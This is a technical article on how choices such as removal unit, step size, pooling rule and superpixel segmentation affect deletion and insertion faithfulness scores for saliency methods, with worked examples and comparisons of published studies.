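# Patch size, step size and segmentation in saliency faithfulness curves

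## How a faithfulness curve is built

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and scores each part of that input for its influence on the model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "sheep" with probability 0.9, the method returns one number per pixel. Researchers usually show these numbers as a coloured overlay called a saliency map or heat map. For text, the method scores words or pieces of words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the result as a vector with one entry per input feature, which splits the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features.

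Dozens of saliency methods exist, and they often disagree, so anyone choosing one needs a test. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best-known test removes the highest-scored parts of the input first, records how fast the model's output falls, and reports the area under that curve. Research groups differ on all the choices that affect this area: what counts as one part, how many parts are removed at a time, where removal stops, and which formula turns the curve into a number.

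Six methods recur in published comparisons. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, and Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, cover them between them:

- Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, that is, how much a tiny change there would move the output.
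- Integrated Gradients adds up those derivatives along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, conserving the total, until it reaches the pixels.
- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the small map that results to the size of the image.
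- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the output drops.
- Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the change a feature makes when it joins each possible subset of the other features.

These maps differ greatly in resolution. Samek and colleagues ran occlusion with patches of 32×32 pixels, which gives broad blobs, while Integrated Gradients produces a separate value for every pixel. The choice between removing single pixels and removing large blocks affects the test results for these two kinds of map differently.

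### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that authors often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. To show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions because they would distrust predictions with odd-looking explanations, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness.

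Comparing a saliency map with a person's outline of the object has the same problem. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, found a clear example in handwritten digits. Their maps gave high scores to some blank pixels beside the strokes of a 3. When they flipped the highest-scored blank pixels, the network's score for "3" dropped quickly, and flipping the highest-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. The network was relying on the gap beside the strokes, but a comparison with an outline of the digit would have counted those scores as errors.

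Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it describes their validation as an open problem. The removal test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. Independence is doubtful for images because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, as Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Deleting one pixel while its neighbours stay is therefore a different experiment from deleting the whole block, which is one reason the size of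 the removed piece matters.

### The deletion test step by step

1. Divide the input into removal units. A unit is the smallest piece that goes as a whole: a pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a connected group of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm), or in text a token, word or sentence. This is the first granularity choice.
2. Score each unit. If the method scores pixels and the units are larger, the evaluator needs a pooling rule. Gevaert and colleagues average the pixel scores inside a segment, so a segment gains nothing from size alone.
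3. Sort the units from highest score to lowest. The order then stays fixed; the evaluator does not rerun the attribution method on the damaged input.
4. Remove the next batch. The number of units in the batch is the step size, the second granularity choice. An image classifier usually expects a full grid of pixels, so "removing" in practice means overwriting, and the replacement method is whatever goes in: a constant colour, random noise, a blur, or inpainting, which fills the hole with content guessed from its surroundings.
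5. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class under explanation, usually the one it predicted at the start.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing is left or until an earlier stopping point. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that evaluators typically go through all the pixels, but that some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.
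7. Compute the area under the curve and average it over many inputs.

Tied scores are easy to overlook in step 3. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the input, gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If the removal unit is a pixel, hundreds of pixels tie, and their order depends on the sorting routine.

Much of the variety in step 4 arises because each point on the curve needs another run of the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, notes that some authors therefore measure only at selected removal levels.

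The notation of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, makes the procedure exact. Let $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$ be the units in sorted order, $f$ the model's output for the chosen class, and $g$ the operation that overwrites one unit. Then

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right).$$

The deletion curve plots $f(x^{(k)})$ against $k/n$, the share of units removed. With step size $s$, the evaluator measures only at $k = 0, s, 2s$ and so on. If removal runs to the end in $m = n/s$ steps of equal size, joining the points with straight lines gives the area

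$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{f\left(x^{((j-1)s)}\right) + f\left(x^{(js)}\right)}{2}.$$

Some papers take a plain average of the recorded outputs instead. Samek and colleagues used the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the drop in output over the first $L$ removals:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right).$$

They then average this over all the images in the data set.

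In a simple example, an image is cut into four quarters, which are removed one at a time from the highest attribution score to the lowest. The model's output is 0.90 for the intact image, then 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 after the successive removals. The AUC, with straight lines joining the points, is 0.30. The AOPC is 0.56, which is the starting output of 0.90 minus 0.34, the average of all five outputs. A faithful attribution should make the AUC small and the AOPC large.

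### Insertion, reversed orders and the random baseline

In insertion, the evaluator instead starts from a blank or blurred version of the input, restores the highest-scored units first and measures how the output rises, so here a large area under the curve is good. Starting with the highest-scored units is called most relevant first (MoRF). Both deletion and insertion can also start with the lowest-scored units, which is called least relevant first (LeRF). Some papers use MIF and LIF instead, for most and least influential first. Authors who write only "deletion" or "insertion" nearly always mean the MoRF form.

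| Procedure | Starting input | What happens first | A faithful attribution gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, MoRF | intact | remove highest-scored units | a fast fall, low AUC, high AOPC |
| Deletion, LeRF | intact | remove lowest-scored units | a slow fall, high AUC |
| Insertion, MoRF | blank or blurred | restore highest-scored units | a fast rise, high AUC |
| Insertion, LeRF | blank or blurred | restore lowest-scored units | a slow rise, low AUC |

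The "higher better" and "lower better" labels are easy to get backwards. In the paper by Blücher and colleagues, the labels beside the formula are the opposite of those in the diagram, and the diagram follows the usual convention.

The four procedures do not give four independent measurements. Restoring the top $k$ units to a blank image produces the same picture as removing the other $n-k$ from the full image. In the four-quarter example, suppose that removing the worst-scored quarters first gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. Inserting the best-scored quarters first then produces the same images in reverse order, so it gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, with the same area of 0.70. Gevaert and colleagues state this identity for removal that continues until no units are left. Their sums leave out one end point, which hardly matters for an image with many units.

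The identity fails if the evaluator stops early, because a short deletion run uses nearly intact images and a short insertion run uses nearly blank ones. It also fails if the two procedures use different fillers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion. They blurred the insertion canvas to avoid sharp edges, because a classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas a balloon. For deletion they avoided blur, which removes too little from a small patch because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings.

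No filler is neutral, so any fall in output is due partly to the lost information and partly to the altered image looking unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about deletion.

That is the main reason for the random baseline, the score from removing units in random order with the same units, step and filler. Any order of removal damages the image, so an attribution method gets credit only for doing better than random order. A MoRF deletion curve should run below the random curve and a LeRF curve above it. But Samek and colleagues found that gradient saliency did worse than random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) also suggests a best-case reference, found by a brute-force search for the order that optimises the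 score.

The random-order baseline must have the same granularity as the curve it is compared with. Blücher and colleagues define this baseline as the expected AUC over all orders and found that it changes with the replacement method, the model, and the number and shape of the superpixels. A deletion score of 0.30 may be excellent if the baseline is 0.60, but worthless if the baseline is also 0.30.

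### From single pixels to patches and back

The earliest version of the test, by Bach and colleagues, flipped single pixels in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The output fell far more slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero, or random pixels, than when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first. In their worked examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time until the predicted class changed. They called the analysis semi-quantitative and recognized that it would not carry over directly to photographs, where a grey box hides a flower well enough but not a grey road.

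Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in the same year. At each step they overwrote one square of 9×9 pixels with uniform random noise. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and summarised the result as AOPC. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and repeated the process ten times to even out the noise. LRP came first on all three data sets. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, which helps explain why nobody at the time ran the test at every possible granularity.

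Petsiuk and colleagues named the deletion and insertion metrics in 2018 and went back to removing pixels, this time all of them. Their pseudocode takes "number of pixels N removed per step" as an input. In their experimental settings, they give the number and size of the random masks that their attribution method needs, but no value for N. On ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet50, they reported deletion scores of 0.108 for their method, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The last two differ by 0.0015 before rounding. A modest change in how the evaluator samples the curve could reverse the order of two methods with scores that close.

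Within three years the unit, the step, the filler, the stopping point and the summary had all changed, so scores from the three papers are not comparable. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) still uses the area under the pixel-flipping curve as an established benchmark for a new metric.

### Changing the unit and changing the step

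The unit and the step both make a test coarser or finer, but they affect the experiment differently.

A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time produces 50,176 altered images. Removing 256 at a time produces only 196, all of which are among the original 50,176. The curve then has fewer points, and the area under it can change because straight lines replace the skipped measurements. In the four-quarter example, removing two quarters per step leaves the outputs 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, which raises the AUC from 0.30 to 0.35 even though the model and the ranking are unchanged.

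Suppose instead that the unit is a patch of 16×16 pixels, removed one at a time. Each patch holds 256 pixels, so this evaluator also makes 196 measurements, at exactly the same shares of the image removed. The two curves have the same resolution, but almost every image the model receives is different. The first altered image in the pixel test lacks the 256 highest-scoring pixels, which may be scattered across the picture, while the first in the patch test lacks a single solid square. Pooling the scores within each patch may also change the order of removal, since a patch with one very high-scoring pixel and 255 low ones ranks lower than that pixel would alone.

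The claim about step size holds only while the pixel order and the replacement values stay the same. If the replacement is noise, both runs must use the same random draw. Inpainting can violate this condition if the software fills each batch from an image that already contains earlier fillings, because the batch size then affects the image it fills from. Pixels with equal saliency scores also need a fixed order.

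If those conditions are met, an evaluator who suspects that the step size affected the result can check by measuring at more points, which requires more runs of the model. Measuring at more points doesn't resolve differences caused by the removal unit. If two methods swap ranks when the evaluator removes patches instead of pixels, both results may be accurate measurements of different experiments, and the evaluator has to decide which kind of removal fits the question being studied.

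## Choosing between single pixels and square patches

An evaluator can remove a quarter of a 224×224 image (12,544 pixels) as scattered single pixels or as far fewer square tiles on a fixed grid. The table compares the damage from each method when the evaluator picks the pixels or tiles at random.

| Removal unit | Units in a quarter of the image | Removed pixels with no intact neighbour | Total length of new edges |
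| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single pixel | 12,544 | almost none | about 37,500 pixels |
| 8×8 tile | 196 | at least 56% | about 4,500 pixels |
| 14×14 tile | 64 | at least 73% | about 2,500 pixels |
| 16×16 tile | 49 | at least 77% | about 2,200 pixels |

Removing scattered single pixels preserves the coarse image. If black replaces a quarter of the pixels, every region keeps about three quarters of its brightness, so a dog is still recognizable, though slightly dimmer and covered in speckle. The speckle is high-frequency noise, meaning that brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next all over the image. Removing square patches can hide an eye or a wheel completely while leaving everything outside the patches intact. A constant filler adds only the straight edges and corners of the patches.

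Samek and colleagues used non-overlapping 9×9 tiles, each covering 0.157% of the image, which corresponds to an input of 227×227 pixels. Each curve has 101 measurements, including one of the intact image. They filled the removed tiles with random noise because they wanted to call a region relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score. This noise varies from pixel to pixel, so their test combined the loss of local content with the kind of speckle that removing scattered pixels produces.

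### Why removing a few pixels can act like an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Deletion can resemble a search for one, because a gradient map ranks pixels by how strongly the output reacts to a change in them, and the evaluator then changes the highest-ranked pixels by a large amount. If the model behaves roughly linearly, the small effects of many pixels can add up to a large one.

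An attacker, however, also chooses the direction of each change, while the evaluator uses the same kind of filler everywhere. Samek and colleagues make this point about the poor results of gradient saliency on their tiles. They say that following the gradient lowers the score only if the change goes in a very particular direction, whereas they were looking for regions where almost any change would lower it.

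Changing a single pixel can alter some networks' predictions. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) measured how the prediction for a photograph of an elephant changed when one pixel's value became unknown. The researchers had expected no effect but found one, although at that size they could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) changed single pixels in images from CIFAR10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs. At the strongest setting, changing one randomly chosen pixel caused a misclassification for almost 80% of the pixels tried. The replacement values could lie far outside the range of a real image, so a black or grey filler should have less effect.

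Insertion has the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a blank canvas and searched for pixels that would raise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. A vision transformer's confidence rose steadily as they filled in at most 2% of the canvas, though the result resembled no recognizable object. The experiment shows that a few meaningless pixels can drive the output, but because the researchers searched for those pixels deliberately, it doesn't show how often an attribution map would pick them.

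*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* provides the most direct evidence about deletion tests. On ImageNet photographs and the convolutional classifier VGG-16, removing random single pixels initially lowered the classifier's score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM scored highest. Taken literally, this result would mean that random numbers are a better explanation than Grad-CAM. Plain gradients and two variants that modify the gradient during backpropagation performed best in the comparison. All three methods leave isolated holes, as random removal does, while Grad-CAM and the other methods leave adjoining ones.

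In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tried to separate the effect of the holes' location from the effect of their spacing. They took between 15,000 and 30,000 of Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixels and removed a random subset of them. The score fell faster than under either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random order, and the advantage over Grad-CAM was largest when they removed about half of the chosen pixels. So both location and spacing matter, although the experiment separates them only approximately, because spreading the holes out also changes which area they cover.

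*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) similarly describes random pixel removal as creating "a large number of disparate artifacts that easily confuse the model". To address this, it removes the least salient pixels first. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) shows why that can help. Removing about 4% of the most important signal changed the predicted class whichever saliency map was used for the ranking, so the test barely separated the methods. When the researchers started with the least important signal, they could remove 20% to 40% before the class changed, which made it easier for differences between the methods to appear.

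In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) keep single pixels but do not zero them. They attribute the fluctuations in ordinary curves to zeroed pixels, which the network may treat as an extra object. Their test instead makes a very small adversarial change to every pixel, then undoes it pixel by pixel in the order given by the map. The images stay close to real photographs, but the test measures which pixels carry the attack, and these may not be the pixels that supported the original prediction.

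There is evidence on the other side too. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, replaced pixels with their values in a blurred copy of the image and estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from artefacts. They borrowed masks from other images and shifted them by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed mask keeps the texture of the holes but has no connection to the content of the picture. Let $F$ be the loss of accuracy when the most important pixels go first, $U$ the loss when the least important go first, and $F^s$ and $U^s$ the same losses with borrowed masks. The part of $F$ due to artefacts then satisfies

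$$F_{\text{artefact}} \le U + \max(F^s - U^s,\ 0).$$

Artefacts can account for at most all of $U$. Borrowed masks carry no information about importance, so the difference between $F^s$ and $U^s$ estimates how much worse the artefacts are in one order than in the other. With 20% of the pixels replaced, the bound was small enough to leave a meaningful ranking, and all four methods were ahead of random order. A pixel test with a mild filler can therefore work. But all four were gradient methods with fine-grained maps, so the experiment did not compare a sharp map with a smooth one, which is the comparison that causes the most trouble.

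### From pixel scores to tile scores

Even a single pixel usually needs pooling, because it has a red, a green and a blue value. For gradient saliency, Samek and colleagues combined the three derivatives with a norm, which discards their signs. For LRP, they added the three scores with their signs intact. Scoring a square patch also requires choosing how to combine values, but there are many more of them.

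Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, ranked tiles by the sum of the scores inside them. The average gives the same order as long as all tiles have the same size. It matters far more whether the evaluator drops the signs before adding. Take two tiles of four pixels each:

- Tile A has the scores 6, −5, 4 and −5.
- Tile B has the scores 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Pooling rule | Tile A | Tile B | Removed first |
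| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sum of signed scores | 0 | 4 | B |
| sum of absolute scores | 20 | 4 | A |
| absolute value of the signed sum | 0 | 4 | B |
| sum of positive scores only | 10 | 4 | A |

With single pixels and signed scores, the evaluator would remove A's pixels scoring 6 and 4 first, then all of B, then A's two negative pixels. The same attribution map therefore gives different removal orders, depending on the unit and the pooling rule.

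The right rule depends on what the scores mean. Some methods produce scores that sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this property completeness in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In a linear model with such scores, removing tile A would leave the output unchanged and removing tile B would lower it by 4. Adding signed scores correctly ranks B first, while adding absolute values would rank A first.

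The sign of a raw gradient, by contrast, shows whether a higher pixel value would raise the output, so a dark pixel with a negative gradient may well support the prediction. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel across a tile even when the model relies heavily on it. On ResNet-50 with 8×8 tiles, Schulz and colleagues found that signed gradients scored 0.002 and absolute gradients 0.287, on a scale where random order scores 0. Cancellation probably does not explain the whole gap, since signed gradients can also rank single pixels poorly. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) compares signed with squared gradients on single-pixel deletion and insertion, which avoids pooling over tiles.

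Whether scores are signed also changes what "least relevant" means. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that removing the lowest-ranked features should do little if the scores are unsigned, but may raise accuracy if they are signed, because the lowest signed scores mark evidence against the class. The ideal shape of a LeRF curve therefore differs between signed and unsigned scores.

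Recent papers differ on whether to keep the sign of a relevance score when ranking patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps it. On ImageNet, its method came slightly behind its closest rival when the most relevant patches were removed first, with an area under the curve of 0.165 against 0.161, and ahead when the least relevant were removed first, with 0.548 against 0.530. We would expect this pattern if negative scores mainly help to find harmful patches, although the method led in both orders on two other data sets. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that take images and text together, ranks patches by absolute value. A patch that counts strongly against the answer is then removed early, which can raise the deletion curve at the start.

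### Sharp maps and smooth maps

Gradient maps are sharp and noisy, and two neighbouring pixels in the same area of fur can receive very different scores. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of this noise to max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back to that one position. An untrained ResNet50 shows a similar pattern, which suggests that much of the fine texture comes from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

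Pooling over tiles reduces such noise. If the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, averaging over an 8×8 tile divides their typical size by 8, and averaging over a 16×16 tile divides it by 16, while preserving any signal the pixels share. A noisy map's ranking can therefore improve as the tiles grow, if the model's real evidence is about as large as a tile. If the evidence is a thin line, pooling dilutes it with its surroundings.

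Grad-CAM behaves differently because its map is already smooth. For a 224×224 input, the map usually has 7×7 values on ResNet-50 and 14×14 on VGG-16 before interpolation, so each value covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide. Pixels inside an 8×8 tile therefore have nearly equal scores, and pooling hardly changes the order. The ranking of single pixels within a 32- or 16-pixel square comes from the interpolation formula, because the model provides no information at that scale.

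A single-pixel test treats smooth and sharp saliency maps unequally. When a Grad-CAM map has a single smooth peak, its 256 highest-scored pixels form a solid blob about 18 pixels across, so Grad-CAM in effect undergoes a patch test. A gradient map on the same image produces 256 scattered holes, and any adversarial effect of those holes influences its result. Tiles produce the same kind of hole for both methods, which is the best reason to prefer them when comparing sharp maps with smooth ones.

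The usual random baseline does not solve this problem, because random single pixels are scattered too, which makes them much harder for Grad-CAM to beat than random tiles would be. The shifted masks that Brocki and Chung took from other images are a better control here, since a smooth map is then compared with equally smooth masks in the wrong places.

Tiles also have drawbacks. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, computed occlusion maps for a model that detects floods in 512×512 radar images, using windows 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide. The small windows gave low scores because hiding so little barely changed the prediction. The large ones merged a narrow river and its banks into one score, so the map could not show which had mattered. Ancona and colleagues saw a related effect in photographs, where occlusion maps concentrated on the main subject only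 with larger patches. These results are about making maps, but a deletion test with large tiles has the same limit, because a method cannot score higher by locating the river within a tile.

### Sensitivity-n with pixels and with tiles

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test called Sensitivity-n that avoids the sorted order altogether. The evaluator picks a random set $T$ of $n$ pixels, sets them to zero and records how far the output $S$ falls. The evaluator also adds up the scores $R_i$ that the method gave to those pixels. After many random sets, the result is the correlation

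$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\sum_{i \in T} R_i,\; S(x) - S(x_{T=0})\right).$$

A value near 1 means that sets with more attribution cause larger drops, and a value of zero means that the scores do not predict the drops.

Schulz and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They varied $n$ from one pixel to 80% of the image, drew 100 random sets for each value and averaged the correlations over 1,000 images. With single pixels, every method's scores stayed within the lowest 10% of the scale, and the methods were hard to tell apart. When they masked 8×8 tiles instead, the scores reached about 30% of the scale and differences between methods became visible.

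Part of the reason is that a few thousand scattered pixels are a representative sample of the image, so every random set contains about the same amount of attribution and of the dog, which leaves little variation to correlate. Tiles vary more, because one set may cover the dog's face and another only grass. Switching from pixels to 8×8 tiles at the same $n$ makes the spread of the attribution sums 8 times as large for a map with equal scores inside each tile, but does not increase it for a map of pure pixel noise.

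Higher scores with tiles show that the test has more power to detect differences at that scale, but they do not prove that tiles measure faithfulness better. For example, occlusion with 8×8 patches was near perfect for small sets because its saliency scores are the drops in output from blanking 8×8 tiles. When the set is a single tile ($n = 64$), the evaluation repeats the measurement that produced the map, so the correlation must be 1 if the grid and the filler match.

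The advantage faded as the sets grew, because the effect of removing many tiles together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels, or 31 tiles, the method Schulz and colleagues proposed did best. When they removed 8×8 tiles progressively, occlusion scored far worse than Grad-CAM. A test whose unit matches one method's unit favors that method, so evaluators should check for such matches before drawing conclusions from a win.

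### Vision transformers and their input patches

The natural tile for a vision transformer is the patch that the model itself uses. The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the later layers process. The common ViT-B/16 uses 16×16 patches, so a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Removing one whole patch changes exactly one input token, while removing 1% of the pixels at random, about 500, alters roughly 92% of the patches.

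Tiles that do not line up with the patch grid cause a milder version of the same problem. The 14×14 tiles that Schulz and colleagues used on convolutional networks would fit a ViT-B/16 badly. Of the 256 tiles in an image, only 16 lie inside a single patch, while 96 overlap two patches and 144 overlap four. The second tile along the diagonal covers 144 pixels of one patch, 24 of each of two others and 4 of a fourth. Removing it damages four tokens but fully removes none. If the attribution method gives one score per patch, the tile's score also mixes four patch scores. Tiles of 8×8 pixels stay within patches, but each removes only a quarter of a token's content.

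Several papers from 2026 therefore remove the model's own patches. Su and Luo remove all 196 in turn. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) masks whole patches because its two attribution methods give only one score per patch. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds up the pixel scores inside each patch so that pixel-level and patch-level methods can be compared on the same grid, but it reports this for only one image. *Tracing the Evidence* alters the pixels behind each image token and runs the changed image through the encoder again, so the model receives a complete image at every step.

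Other papers from the same year still remove pixels. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) deletes 224 pixels at a time from transformer inputs and compares each curve with that of a random map on the same image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) ranks pixels in 64×64 images of semiconductor wafers and applies the same procedure to convolutional networks and a transformer with 4×4 patches.

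| Study | What goes at a time | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Su and Luo | one patch | zeros |
| Kibria and Lafond | about 10 patches (5% of the ranking) | median colour of the training images |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | all patches outside the top *k* | mean colour of each patch |
| *Sparse but Not Simpler* | 224 pixels | zeros |
| Jia and colleagues | about 205 pixels (5% of the image) | zeros |

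In the wafer study, each 205-pixel step covers the equivalent of 12.8 patches, so most steps end partway through a patch even if the map gives all its pixels the same score. The maps also differ in resolution. The transformer's explanation has 16×16 values, while Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that shrinks its grid from stage to stage, has 2×2 values stretched over the whole wafer. The deletion AUC was 0.211 for the 16×16 map and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the three models explained with Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly each method reads the model's internal workings, which they take to include the spatial scale of the explanation. The pixel test alone cannot separate the effect of directness from that of spatial scale.

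Converting saliency maps to a common resolution always favours some methods over others. *DAVE* (2026) stretches patch-level maps to full size with bilinear interpolation and then deletes pixels. The stretched scores vary smoothly inside each patch, so deletion follows contour lines across the patch grid and partly damages many tokens, in an order that the patch-level method never computed. Summing pixel scores within each patch, as in *Matryoshka attribution*, instead disadvantages methods with finer detail, which lose that detail before the test begins. *Learn to Rank* (2026) credits such detail for its good results against patch-level methods. That may be right, but a finer map can also score better on pixel deletion because it scatters the deleted pixels.

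Running both tests helps to distinguish these explanations, because a gain from better location should remain when the test removes whole patches, while a gain from scattered holes should shrink. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests vision transformers both ways, and reports pixel-level deletion and insertion separately from the removal of whole parts of the image. At part level, the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the measured effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods.

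## Choosing a segmentation algorithm and the number of superpixels

A 32×32 tile may cover half a dog's ear and part of the fence behind it, so removing the tile tests both together. Superpixels avoid some of this mixing because they follow the edges in the image. However, they require choosing a segmentation algorithm and a number of segments, and both choices change the scores.

### How the algorithms divide an image

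*Superpixels* (Stutz, Hermans and Leibe, 2016) lists the properties most researchers expect of a superpixel segmentation. The segments should cover every pixel exactly once, each should be connected, and their borders should follow edges in the image. Where the image has no edges, the segments should be compact and evenly spaced. The user should also be able to set the number of segments. Full coverage matters most for a deletion test, because the evaluator would never remove a pixel that belongs to no segment.

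SLIC meets most of these requirements with a form of k-means clustering. It starts from $K$ centres spread evenly over the image. Each pixel joins the nearest centre, with distance measured in both colour and position. Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat until the centres settle. A final clean-up reattaches stray fragments. For an image with $N$ pixels, the usual distance between a pixel and a centre is

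$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{N}{K}},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels and $S$ is roughly the width of one segment. The compactness setting $m$ controls how much position counts relative to colour.

In a 224×224 image with 49 centres, $S$ is 32. Suppose a pixel lies 24 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 2, and 12 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. With $m = 10$, the distances to A and B are 7.8 and 6.3, so the pixel joins B. With $m = 1$, they are 2.1 and 5.0, so it joins A. Segments are therefore ragged and follow colour when the compactness $m$ is low, and become nearly square as it rises.

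Quickshift forms segments by linking pixels, without preset centres. For each pixel, it estimates the density of pixels nearby in colour and position. It then links the pixel to its nearest neighbour with a higher density, unless that neighbour is farther away than a set maximum. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one segment. Stutz and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind usually offer no control over the number of segments or their compactness. A photograph of a clear sky may produce a handful of segments and one of a crowded street several hundred, so an average over such images mixes results from very different segment sizes.

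Segment Anything (SAM), a neural network that Meta released in 2023, divides an image into objects and their parts instead of areas of similar colour. It can return a striped shirt as one segment, while SLIC would tend to separate the stripes. SAM's masks can overlap or leave gaps, so an evaluator has to assign each pixel to exactly one segment before removing any segments.

| Method | What determines the borders | Control over the number |
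| --- | --- | --- |
| fixed grid | position only | exact |
| SLIC | colour and position | approximate |
| Quickshift | peaks in the density of similar pixels | indirect |
| SAM | learned outlines of objects and parts | indirect |

Segmentation algorithms often return only approximately the requested number of superpixels. In *SUPERVISE*, Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026) give an example in which two algorithms, both set to 350 superpixels, return 356 and 427. They also collected published accuracy scores for SLIC at 500 superpixels and found values from 0.946 to 0.959, although the papers share code and default settings. "SLIC, 500 segments" therefore does not fully describe a removal unit. An evaluator should at least record the actual number of segments in each image.

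### Measuring the damage before comparing methods

Blücher and colleagues measured how segmentation affects the model before any attribution method comes into play. They removed superpixels in random order, recorded the probability of the class the model had originally predicted, and took the area under the curve. Averaged over random orders $\pi$ of the $n$ superpixels, this gives their reliability score, which they call R-OMS:

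$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f\left(x^{(s)}_{\pi}\right)\right].$$

Here $x^{(s)}_{\pi}$ is the image after the first $s$ removals. The score is the same quantity as the random baseline of a deletion test, but Blücher and colleagues use it for a different purpose. They take a high value as a sign that the model can still use the remaining content.

Scoring the original class matters because the model's confidence in whichever class currently ranks first can rise again late in the curve. The model may confidently classify a photograph covered in constant-colour squares as "checkerboard", or an inpainting program may add a recognisable object, such as a duck.

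Blücher and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time and summarised how far the score moved, using interquartile ranges:

| Design choice | Spread in the reliability score |
| --- | --- |
| replacement method | 0.188 |
| number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| model | 0.055 |
| shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

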